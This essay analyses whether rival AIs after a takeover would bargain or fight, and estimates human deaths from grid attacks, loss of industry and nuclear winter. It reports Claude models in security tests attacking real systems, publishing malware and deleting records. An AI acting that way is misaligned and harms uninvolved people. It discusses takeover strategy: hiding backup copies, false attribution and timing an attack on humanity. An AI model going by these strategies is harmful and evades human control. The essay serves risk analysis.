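Christiano's argument depends on AIs failing to make a deal that would leave all of them better off. Some writers expect capable AIs to make that deal, because war destroys things that both sides want. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* cites many social scientists' view that war usually costs more, risks more and wastes more than trade, provided both sides are rational, well informed and able to negotiate. The commenter was discussing AIs and humans, but the point applies better to two AIs, because an AI has more to lose by fighting an equal than by fighting people.

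A stronger version of this view is that two sides fight only if they disagree about who would win, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Two superintelligences should be able to compare evidence, agree on the odds and divide what they are fighting over to match. In the example of the two companies, if both AIs agree that the leader would win 80% of the time, the leader takes about 80% of the power stations without a war. If they can't agree by talking, they could promise to settle the whole dispute by the result of a simulated war or of a real fight over 1% of the territory.

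### Merging instead of dividing

AIs might also be able to settle through a value handshake, an option that states lack, in which rivals build, or become, a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. *Value handshakes*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander. An AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an AI from the Andromeda galaxy wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If both know that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, they can replace themselves with one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

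Alexander lists several harms of war that the AIs would avoid by settling. Either AI might lose and be wiped out, both would have to put resources into weapons, and a third party might defeat the weakened winner. The loser might also destroy everything out of desperation.

Two AIs can also get more by merging than by simply dividing territory. Suppose a tonne of iron makes two boxes of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and a tonne of brass makes one box of paperclips or two of thumbtacks. If two equal AIs split 100 tonnes of each metal evenly, one can make 150 boxes of paperclips and the other 150 boxes of thumbtacks. A merged AI can use all the iron for paperclips and all the brass for thumbtacks, and make 200 boxes of each. Separate AIs could get the same result by trading, but they would have to keep trusting each other.

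The AIs would have to combine their goals carefully. If a paperclip and a thumbtack took the same resources to make, a successor that maximised 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks would make only paperclips, since each paperclip would add more to the total than a thumbtack. The AIs would have to write the division of resources into the successor's goal, for example by having it maximise paperclips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4, which would lead it to spend 60% of its resources on paperclips. They would also have to locate their own goals first, and in a neural network the parts that encode a goal may be hard to separate from the rest.

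### Secrets about strength

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon's work to explain why rational AIs might fight even though another outcome would be better for all of them. One cause is private information about who is stronger or more willing to fight.

Suppose the leader doesn't know how many hidden copies the newcomer has. A weak newcomer, with few copies, would win a war 20% of the time, and a strong one, with many, would win 60% of the time. The prize is worth 100 and each side loses 5 by fighting, so a weak newcomer will accept anything above 15, while a strong one will hold out for 55. The leader can make one final offer. If it offers 55, it is certain to get peace and keeps 45. If it offers 15, it keeps 85 when the newcomer is weak, but when the newcomer is strong they fight, and the leader's expected payoff is 35.

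If the two cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 60 on average, so the leader makes it, and there is a 50% chance of war. The low offer remains the better choice until the leader is more than 80% sure that the newcomer is strong. War can break out even though neither AI has reasoned badly, because the leader doesn't know whether the newcomer is strong. A strong newcomer can't easily prove that it is, since a weak one would also claim to be strong.

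The AIs could solve this by proving how strong they are. If proof is easy and safe, even moderately strong AIs will usually provide it, because rivals will assume that an AI offering no proof is weak. But the newcomer can't safely show the leader where its hidden copies are. Clifton suggests that each AI could send a copy of itself to meet a copy of the other. The copies would inspect each other and report only what the AIs need to reach a bargain, such as the odds of victory.

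In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton develop the theory for computer agents that can see each other's workings. Each agent reveals its secrets only if the other commits to an agreement, which could include a promise not to exploit those secrets. According to Clifton, agents that can do this always have a stable outcome available in which nothing is wasted.

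That result assumes the inspection is genuine. The newcomer could hand over a doctored copy, or an accurate one while other copies with different orders wait offline. Checking the machines it runs on would help expose a doctored copy but not the hidden ones. A trusted third party could run the servers, if the AIs could find one that neither of them could fool. An AI might also weaken itself just by admitting that it has a secret advantage. AIs that distrust each other enough to go to war may also be unable to agree on how to inspect each other.

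### Promises that stop being worth keeping

In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. This can cause a war even if the AIs have no secrets from each other.

Suppose the leader would win a war today 80% of the time, but the newcomer is growing faster, and in a month the leader's chance will be only 30%. On average, a war today would leave the leader with 75 and the newcomer with 15, so both would prefer a permanent 80/20 split of the prize. But in a month the newcomer could expect 65 from a war, so it would have no reason to settle for 20. The leader can foresee this, so it attacks now. The newcomer could prevent the war if it could credibly commit to staying small or to compensating the leader later.

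An advantage to striking first can have the same effect between equals. If whichever AI attacks first wins with probability *f*, and war costs each side a fraction *c* of the prize, each AI needs a share of at least *f* − *c* to hold back. Both can have that much only if:

*f* ≤ ½ + *c*

If each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting, peace without binding promises becomes impossible once the first to strike wins more than 55% of the time. With losses of 30% each, such a peace is still possible even when the first to strike wins 80% of the time.

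The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that, in standard theories of international relations, wars happen largely because rivals can't make reliable commitments. The centre, a London research group that studies AI conflict, adds that rivals without enforceable agreements keep losing resources even when they aren't fighting. For example, two AIs at peace might each have to guard every power station against the other.

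### Demands that clash

A better ability to make commitments can also cause a war. Suppose war is so destructive that two equal AIs would each get only 25 from it. Before they meet, each can either commit to accepting nothing less than 60 or stay flexible. A flexible AI gives in to a committed one, but two committed AIs fight. The table shows what one AI gets.

| | Rival stays flexible | Rival commits to 60 |
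|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 40 |
| Commit to 60 | 60 | 25 |

An AI that thinks there is a 30% chance of its rival committing gets 49.5 on average if it commits and 47 if it stays flexible. If both AIs think this, both commit and they fight. The game also has an equilibrium in which each AI commits 40% of the time and neither can do better by changing its odds. In that case, both commit and go to war 16% of the time.

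Clifton points out that more honesty or stronger promises won't fully solve this problem, because AIs will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. An AI that commits first and makes sure its rival knows can get 60, so each AI has a reason to commit quickly. Making threats more believable could also lead AIs to make more of them.

Researchers have proposed several partial fixes. *Boomerang* suggests a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each AI can see what the others have done and withdraw. Clifton suggests layered commitments, in which AIs whose demands clash try a second bargaining procedure before they fight. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues. Under certain conditions, rational agents would all choose a method that leaves none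 of them worse off than if it had given in completely. In the table's example, two committed AIs would then get at least 40 each instead of 25. The result depends on assumptions that the Center would like to relax or understand better.

### AIs that mind fighting less

In all these examples, each AI cares only about what it gets. Training could produce less peaceful goals. Clifton notes that if developers reward whichever AI scores highest against its opponents, an AI can gain by harming opponents as well as by improving its own performance.

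Suppose two equally strong AIs would each lose 5 in a war over a prize of 100. If each cares only about its own share, both prefer any split between 45/55 and 55/45 to war. If each counts every unit its rival gets as half a unit lost, that range narrows to between about 48/52 and 52/48. If each counts it as a full unit lost, only an even split remains, and neither AI strictly prefers it to war. Clifton considers goals this spiteful unlikely, but milder spite makes every other cause of war more dangerous because it leaves fewer acceptable deals.

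An AI might also deliberately change its goals to cooperate, promise or threaten more effectively, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. This would work only if others could see at least part of the new goals. An AI that wanted to keep its word would be easier to cooperate with, while one that wanted revenge would be more frightening and would have a reason to carry out its threats even when that no longer helped it.

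Fearon's model also treats each side as a single decision-maker. An AI made up of a million copies might be more like a country whose rulers profit from a war while others suffer the losses. The copies that decide whether to attack could have reason to start a war that hurts the AI as a whole if they expect to gain territory while other copies lose their data centres.

### Why being clever might not be enough

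Clifton accepts that AIs may become much better than states at revealing their intentions and keeping promises, but doubts that this would always bring peace.

Early in a takeover, AIs may be unable to read each other but able to build successors that others can read. A rival might get ahead while they do this. Suppose each side's industry doubles every week and one AI stops growing for ten days to redesign itself. Its share of the combined industry falls from 50% to 27%. If a war at the start would lose each side 5% of the prize, the AI could expect 45% from fighting, so it might prefer to fight. The incentive would be weaker if the AI could redesign itself while its factories kept running, which seems plausible because the work is mostly research.

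AIs may also be able to start a destructive war before they can build a trustworthy successor, examine a rival's mind or foresee how their own commitments might clash. If so, Clifton thinks they may not be much better than humans at avoiding war. Goldstein argues that AIs and humans would struggle to bargain, partly because people find it hard to measure an AI's abilities or interpret how it works. Early AIs might have the same trouble assessing each other.

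Even very advanced AIs could face limits on computation. A civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power. Clifton's example involves civilisations in the far future, so it is less relevant to people on Earth in the months after a takeover.

### Which ability comes first

Much of the disagreement about whether AIs would settle is about timing. One forum commenter, asked whether AIs would boil the oceans, expects world peace before anyone has the industry to do it, because the technology for negotiating and making commitments will also have improved. The commenter guesses that boiling the oceans would speed up growth by only a few days, so most AIs at peace would gain little from it.

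This forecast is plausible if reading another AI's mind is mainly a software problem, because AIs might then solve it before they could build the enormous number of machines needed to boil the oceans. Epoch AI's newsletter piece *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or something comparable within a year or two, but argues that people should think harder about what projects such as a Dyson sphere would require. The longer heavy industry takes to build, the more time AIs have to learn to trust each other.

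But AIs could kill a great many people without that much industry. They might attack power grids or release pathogens much earlier, so three possible orders of arrival matter.

| Order of arrival | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Reliable deals, then the ability to kill billions | AIs settle before a war can kill billions |
| The ability to kill billions, then reliable deals, then enough industry to ruin the planet | A war could kill billions, but a later deal might save the biosphere |
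| The ability to kill billions, then enough industry to ruin the planet, then reliable deals | A war or an industrial race could destroy people and the biosphere |

In the middle row, which seems the most likely of the three, the commenter's forecast about the oceans and Clifton's warning about early AIs are both correct. States already have weapons that can kill enormous numbers of people, and an AI might need only to capture or copy them, whereas nobody yet knows how to verify an advanced AI's goals. The third row is harder to rule out than it looks, because making themselves trustworthy is slow and AIs in a race have a reason to put it off. A discussion on *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* raises the possibility that intense early competition could boil the oceans even if the AIs were working for people.

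Weak AIs may also have a reason to attack early. Suppose an AI must first defeat humanity, with probability *P*, and then win a contest among *N* equally matched AIs. Its chance of success is *P*/*N*, so waiting helps only while *P* grows faster than *N*.

If the AI starts alone with a 1% chance of defeating humanity, and that chance doubles each year while the number of AIs grows by half, it should wait. After about six and a half years it can be sure of defeating humanity, and with some 15 contenders its overall chance is almost 7%. If the number of AIs triples each year instead, its prospects get worse as it waits, so it should attack immediately, even with a 1% chance. An AI whose developer is about to replace it with a version that has different goals is in a similar position.

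The model assumes that one AI must eventually take everything, which the optimists deny. An AI with a 1% chance of victory should prefer a 2% share to fighting, as long as it trusts the others to let it keep that share. So an early attack is rational only if the AIs can't yet make reliable deals. Attacks at such poor odds would also usually fail, and people would probably respond by tightening security. If one AI came close to winning, the others would have reason to join forces against it, perhaps with human help.

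Gradual progress could make compromise more attractive, because for a long time no AI would be strong enough to defeat the rest. But a peace that relies on retaliation works only if the victim survives the first attack and can find out who was responsible. An AI that could disable every rival at once, or attack anonymously, would have much less to fear from breaking the peace.

### One superintelligence or many

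The chance of a lasting war also affects whether people should prefer one superintelligence or several. In their draft paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several, partly because some of them might be friendly. Even if most were unfriendly, humanity could keep some influence, much as small countries gain influence by joining coalitions. Unlike a single ruler, one of several unfriendly AIs might need allies, which could give it a reason to bargain with people.

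They make an exception for persistent conflict, and a simple calculation shows how much war their conclusion can tolerate. Suppose humanity survives with probability *a* under one superintelligence, with probability *m* under many that keep the peace, and never in a lasting war. If lasting war has probability *w*, many AIs are safer when:

*w* < 1 − *a*/*m*

If *a* is 10%, as in their thought experiment, and *m* is 50%, many AIs are safer than one unless the chance of lasting war is above 80%. If *m* is only 12%, one superintelligence is safer when the chance of war is above 17%. The conclusion therefore depends as much on how well people would do among peaceful AIs as on how often AIs would fight.

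A value handshake complicates the comparison between one AI and many, since it could merge many AIs into a single successor. If a tenth of the AIs were friendly and had a tenth of the bargaining power, the successor would give humanity's interests a small but guaranteed weight. That is probably better for human survival than a 10% chance that a single ruling AI is friendly, because keeping people alive would take so few resources.

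Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't estimate how likely persistent conflict is. They acknowledge that it could be common enough to make accepting the one-time risk of building a single superintelligence the safer choice, and they say that readers who think so should reverse all of their safety recommendations.

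## What rival AIs would attack, and what happens to people when power and supplies fail

If rival AIs failed to reach a settlement, each would try to deprive the other of what it needs to keep running. People need many of the same things, so the death toll would depend largely on which targets the AIs chose and how long the damage lasted.

### What an AI needs

An AI runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling and networks. A power cut stops the AI, but it can restart when the power returns. Losing the chips is worse because the AI has to replace them. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, describes what replacing them would take without human help. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, build data centres and power plants, and repair everything that wore out. Cotra calls a population of AIs that could do all this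 self-sufficient, and points out that AIs that killed everyone before reaching that stage would also be killing themselves.

Cotra thinks AIs could become self-sufficient within five years and are more likely than not to do so within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they disagree mostly about robots. Lee expects that even after someone builds a robot as capable as a human body, making 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair would take another 10 to 20 years. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. She adds that superintelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and design tiny machines that copy themselves.

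Lee's estimate relies on how slowly human companies have introduced delivery robots and self-driving cars, so it is a weak guide to what a superintelligence could build in ten years. It is a better guide to the first few months after the two AIs in the example escape. If they fought then, both would probably still depend on human workers and a human power grid.

### Forms of attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the steps a state could take to stop a rival state's AI project. The state would start by spying on the developers. It could then covertly sabotage the project, so that training went badly or chips failed more often than usual. If that didn't work, it could openly attack data centres or their power plants, first with software and then with missiles. The last step is a wider war, in which it might attack many data centres or threaten targets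 unrelated to AI.

Two AIs could do the same to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues rank these steps by how far they escalate a conflict, but a lower-ranked step can harm more people. A missile that hits a data centre in an empty desert might kill a few dozen staff. A software attack on a power plant ranks lower, but it could kill many more people if the plant also supplies a city.

| Attack | What the rival loses | Likely harm to people |
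|---|---|---|
| Spying and hidden sabotage of software | Secrets and reliable computing | Little, if the damage stays on the rival's machines |
| Destroying a remote data centre | Chips | Deaths among staff and people nearby |
| Disabling a shared power plant or grid | Electricity | Deaths in homes and hospitals, rising with the length of the blackout |
| Cutting supply chains | Fuel, spare parts and new chips | Shortages of food and medicine, possibly in many countries |
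| War through human states and armies | Territory, factories and human helpers | Anything from thousands of deaths to billions |

Hendrycks and colleagues think that missiles would probably be unnecessary, but that nobody could protect a large data centre from them. Current defences can't stop a hypersonic missile from hitting a building above ground. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage the site in the meantime. They recommend building data centres far from cities, as nuclear powers did with missile silos. That would keep people away from the explosions, but anyone sharing a grid with the data centre could still lose electricity.

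Public infrastructure may also be easier to attack than the AI itself. Software such as a web browser gets frequent updates, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that power and water systems can go years or even decades without them, because operators can't interrupt the service or because the developer has gone out of business. The easiest way to hurt an AI with well-defended data centres could therefore be to attack the utility that supplies them.

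States may build AI agents that can attack electricity, fuel and water before any superintelligence exists. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect states to want such agents because threatening mass civilian deaths is a powerful way to coerce other governments. If a state loses control of a software agent, the agent can copy itself and, unlike an armed drone, won't run out of fuel or ammunition. A superintelligence that captured one of these agents would have a weapon designed to hurt civilians, even if its own enemy was another AI.

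An AI could also fight through human governments by persuading, paying or deceiving them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of the main things they needed to know was who was responsible. An AI that made its own attack look like the work of a foreign state might get the United States to bomb a rival AI's data centres in that country. The two governments, at least one of them nuclear-armed, would then have their own reasons to keep fighting, so a peace deal between the AIs might not end the war.

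Some of the fighting might be hard to notice. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, which discusses state-controlled AIs, describes a war of attrition in which each side causes many small failures to slow the other down while avoiding detection. People might experience this as years of unexplained power cuts and late deliveries.

### Intrusions by current AIs

AIs can already break into systems they were never meant to reach. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models did this during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions to attack fictional targets in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

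Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In each run, a single copy of a model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

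These incidents are relevant to how precise AI attacks would be, because the models harmed people who had nothing to do with their tasks. A superintelligence should be much better at identifying its target. But Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning they were willing to risk harm to finish a task, and greater ability alone wouldn't fix that. The incidents are not evidence that AIs want to fight. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide anything. The damage it describes was to data and accounts, which is much less serious than shutting down a grid.

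### Reasons to limit the damage

An AI that hopes to win has good reason to leave power plants, ports and chip factories standing, since it could use them afterwards. The Metasophist argues that AI attacks could also be very precise, so leaders might use AI where they would hesitate to use a nuclear weapon. This precision could make wars less deadly but more common.

Whether an AI would attack the public grid depends partly on which side needs the grid more. Suppose two AIs use equal amounts of electricity. The attacker gets a fraction *g* of its supply from the grid, and its rival gets a fraction *h*. If the attacker destroys the grid, its share of the electricity that the two of them have left is:

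share = (1 − *g*) / (2 − *g* − *h*)

Suppose two AIs have equal power supplies and one of them destroys the grid. If both get 80% of their power from it, each loses most of its supply and they remain equal. But if the attacker has built its own plants and gets only 20% from the grid, its share of their combined power rises from 50% to 80%. The first AI to secure its own power supply therefore has the strongest reason to destroy everyone else's. It could secure that supply long before it was fully self-sufficient, because building power plants is easier than replacing the whole chip industry.

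In the example, the newcomer shares a power station with a city of two million. If the leader relied on the same grid, it might disconnect only the newcomer's data centre and leave the city's supply alone. If the leader had its own supply, it could destroy the station without losing power, and the newcomer would need longer to repair the station than to reconnect its data centre. The newcomer might wreck the grid out of desperation if it was losing.

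### Hidden copies

Eliminating a rival would be much harder than weakening it. The Metasophist quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks an AI could hide thousands of backup copies on insecure computers around the world and become practically impossible to destroy. If the leader has a probability *r* of destroying each copy, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all *n* copies is *r*ⁿ. With a 99% success rate against each of 1,000 copies, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of destroying them all. For a 50% chance, it would need a success rate of about 99.93% against each copy.

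An attacker facing those odds might prefer to destroy the networks and power supplies that every copy needs. An article in Vox makes a similar point about humans, who might be able to kill a rogue AI only by killing large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme options: an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, a global internet shutdown, and a specialised AI that would fight the rogue one. The study found none of them reliable and warned of catastrophic collateral damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

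A superintelligence would have better options than the humans in that study. It could search for copies far faster and would know more about how another AI might hide.

The leading AI might also not need to find every copy of a newcomer. A backup on someone's laptop can't do much without chips and factories. If the leader destroys the newcomer's large data centres and then has a thousand times as much industry, it could keep that lead and tolerate the surviving copies, unless even a tiny rival could do it serious harm. So broad attacks make most sense if small survivors remain dangerous and the attacker no longer needs what it is destroying. Early in a war, the attacker probably would still need it.

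### Whether being useful protects people

AIs that depend on human workers have a reason to keep some people alive. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough to support an AI civilisation if millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. For example, if the AIs needed a material from a mine in Chile, they would need workers there.

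Even 50 million workers would be less than 1% of humanity. But those workers would need food, water and medical care, and so would the people who supply these things. Early on, an AI would probably struggle to keep its workers alive if the society around them collapsed, so its dependence on them would protect many more people than it employed.

The same dependence makes those workers targets for a rival, especially those whose knowledge is hard to replace. Lee points out that chip factory staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine working. He thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. An AI might therefore weaken its rival more by killing a few thousand chip engineers than by destroying a large city.

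The engineers would be safer if both AIs needed them. Cotra describes the Taiwanese company TSMC as the bottleneck in making advanced AI chips, so two new superintelligences might well depend on the same factories. The engineers would lose that protection once one side had stockpiled enough chips or built its own factory.

People would probably be in the greatest danger if one AI became self-sufficient while its rival still needed people. The self-sufficient AI could attack the whole society that supported its rival without losing anything it needed. If both AIs were self-sufficient, neither could weaken the other by killing people or help itself by protecting them. Cotra describes a still later stage at which humans would be "worse than useless" at any physical task, whether mining ore or blowing something up. They would then have little to offer as allies.

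People could choose a side before then. If the AIs were evenly matched, even weak allies might decide the outcome, and each AI might promise to protect those who helped it, though it might not be able to keep that promise. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure, because they need to find only one flaw while defenders have to fix them all. Neutral countries might be safer if they could manage without imported fuel, medicine and food.

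### What short blackouts do

On 23 December 2015, hackers broke into the computer systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within about six hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand, which was possible because the heavy equipment still worked.

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for around ten hours. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the power cut, adjusting for temperature, holidays and COVID-19. They estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95% chance that the true number was between 28 and 300. Officials had confirmed only seven. The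 increase was clearest among women over 84, and Portugal had no clear increase.

A separate study of Spain, Konstantinoudis and Riou's *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, found 84 and 83 extra deaths on the two days after the blackout, about 7% more than expected each day. It found no clear increase over the whole week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway. Adding more days also makes a small increase harder to distinguish from chance.

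In August 2003, a blackout in the north-eastern United States caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, a 28% increase, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Possible causes included stopped lifts and subways, slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and summer heat. People in care are especially vulnerable. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with homes that kept it, and found that losing power raised deaths among residents by roughly 25% within a week.

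Scaled to the example's city of two million, the Spanish blackout would have killed about 7 people and the New York blackout about 22. An attack on the city's power station would therefore be a small disaster if engineers could repair the station within a day or two.

### A year without power

If deaths rose in proportion to the length of a blackout, a year without power would kill about 0.3% of Spain's population at the death rate of its 2025 blackout, and about 0.2% of New York's at the rate of its 2003 blackout. The real toll would almost certainly be much higher. People get through a short blackout on food they already have, and hospitals run on generators, but in a long blackout the food and generator fuel run out at about the same time as water and sewage systems fail.

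The length of the blackout depends heavily on whether the attacker damages large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances. Manufacturers often build them to order, which takes 12 to 24 months (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023, *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*). In a war, the factories that make transformers might have no electricity, and an enemy could destroy the replacements.

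A year-long blackout would kill up to 90% of the US population, according to the best-known estimate. William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse attacks, told Congress in 2008 that this was in the right range. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could support about 30 million Americans.

That number seems to underestimate what the land could support. The United States had 76 million people in 1900, when hardly any farms had tractors or electricity, and it still exported food. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that North American yields would fall by about 48% if industry disappeared and stocks ran out, so the fields could still produce about half of what they do now.

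The better argument for a very high death toll is that food might not reach people in time. A city could run out within weeks, months before the next harvest. Most Americans today lack the horses, hand tools and steam trains that Americans had in 1900, and the skills to use them. Most Americans could therefore die, but we can't tell from Graham's comparison with a rural economy how much rationing, evacuation or foreign aid would help. If a war between AIs shut down grids everywhere, there might be no foreign aid.

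### Farming after a global loss of industry

Moersdorf and colleagues modelled what would happen to harvests if electricity failed worldwide and most industry stopped. They studied corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells less than ten kilometres across, then estimated how yields in each cell depended on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, as well as climate and soil.

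Irrigation that needs electricity or diesel stops at the start of the scenario. During the first year, farmers ration the remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. After that, cattle pull the ploughs and provide the only fertiliser.

| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

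The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. They reach 75% in some areas, including parts of central Europe, but average only about 26% in Africa, where many farmers already use little machinery or fertiliser.

These estimates are rough because they come from comparing places that farm in different ways. One result, that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, is clearly suspect. Moersdorf and colleagues expect real losses to be larger than their figures, partly because they had no suitable global data on seed supplies and crop varieties. They also assume that farmers would have enough cattle to work the land, although modern cattle aren't bred for it. An earlier study based on existing literature estimated that yields would fall by 60%.

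A 48% fall in yields might kill fewer than 48% of people, because much of the world's corn and soybean harvest now feeds animals. Suppose 40% of all crops now go to animals and fuel, and people could eat all of it instead. After a 48% fall in yields, they would still have about 87% as much plant food as they eat now, though almost no meat. The world would still grow enough to keep them alive, but many would starve if people couldn't move grain across continents without modern transport or didn't share it fairly.

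### Mass death without extinction

Even a permanent loss of industry probably wouldn't kill everyone. About a billion people lived on Earth in 1800, before tractors, synthetic fertiliser or electricity grids. If farming could again support only that many, about seven billion people would die, but humanity would survive. People would be most likely to survive where they already grow food with few industrial supplies. To kill these survivors too, the AIs would have to hunt them down or make farming impossible almost everywhere, for example by ruining the climate.

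The loss of industry would be much less dangerous to the biosphere than to people. People would probably cut down forests for fuel and kill a great deal of wildlife for food. Nuclear power stations could contaminate the land around them if they lost cooling for too long, as Fukushima did in 2011 after an earthquake and tsunami cut its power. But most of this damage would be regional, and factories without electricity would stop polluting.

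## Nuclear, biological and self-replicating weapons

A war fought only over electricity and supplies could kill billions of people, but it would probably leave many farmers alive and most wild species intact. A war would do worse only if it involved weapons whose effects spread far beyond their targets. Smoke from burning cities can spread that far, and so might a contagious disease or a machine that builds copies of itself out of plants and animals.

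### What an AI would gain from nuclear weapons

An AI could destroy an above-ground data centre with a conventional missile. Nuclear warheads would be more useful against a buried chip factory or a rival that had scattered its computers across a city. But the AI would have to capture the warheads or trick their owners into firing them.

The harm to everyone else depends greatly on whether an AI uses captured warheads itself or tricks nuclear states into fighting. In the example of the two companies' systems, suppose the newcomer has twenty data centres in a desert and the leader destroys them all with captured warheads. People downwind would face radioactive fallout, but little in a desert would burn. If the leader instead tricked two nuclear states into fighting each other, their generals would choose the targets, many of them in or near cities.

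### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires several kilometres away. If the fires merge into a firestorm, the rising air carries black soot upwards. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere lies above the weather, so soot that reaches it can stay for years. Sunlight warms this soot and lifts it further. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, so the ground cools, less rain falls, and crops ripen late or die of cold.

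The climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes. They then fed the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight into a crop model covering maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the changes at sea into a model of ocean fishing. For the death estimates below, they assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year, that countries stop trading food, and that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people. They also assumed that each country gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest.

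| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Fall in crop calories | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | 5 | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies, Russia and China, 4,400 warheads | 150 | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

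The model uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so in the largest war about 80% of people have nothing to eat.

Much of the toll in the middle row comes from the assumptions about sharing. If people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and divided the food evenly worldwide, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. In the largest war, the global food supply would fall by about 77%, from roughly 2,850 calories per person a day to 650, enough to keep only about a third of humanity alive.

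Xia's team left out things that would help, such as hardier crops and foods that grow without sunlight. They also left out the loss of fuel and fertiliser, a serious omission if the warring AIs are already attacking power and transport. A farming study by Moersdorf and colleagues suggests that yields could fall by about 48% without industry. If cold halved what was left, farms would produce about a quarter of what they do now.

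An AI that ran on solar power would have its own reason to avoid this outcome. In the largest war, sunlight over cropland falls by around 70% at its worst, and solar panels would lose a similar share of their power. An AI that ran on nuclear reactors would not lose power this way, and might even welcome the loss of sunlight if its rival depended on solar.

### The dispute over soot

Scientists largely agree that this much soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. They disagree about whether burning cities would put it there.

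*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two teams' models of such a war. Mills and colleagues, at universities and a civilian research centre, found that it would cause a global nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first nuclear weapons, found that it would not. The teams assumed different amounts of soot and different kinds of fire. The Los Alamos team argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres because most of the buildings are concrete.

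Critics noticed that the Los Alamos simulations used dry air. When moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. In later simulations that included moisture, far more soot rose. This is a strong objection to the Los Alamos estimate of how high smoke would rise, but it doesn't affect the point about concrete, because moisture can only add to the lift once a firestorm has formed.

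Wildfires offer some evidence for the nuclear winter models. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, warmed in the sun and stayed up for months, much as the models predict. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and even the smallest war in the table involves 250 times as much.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) points out that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have tended to find severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, because a first strike looks much less useful if its smoke would starve the country that launched it. That may explain why the dispute has lasted so long, but it doesn't settle how well a modern city would burn.

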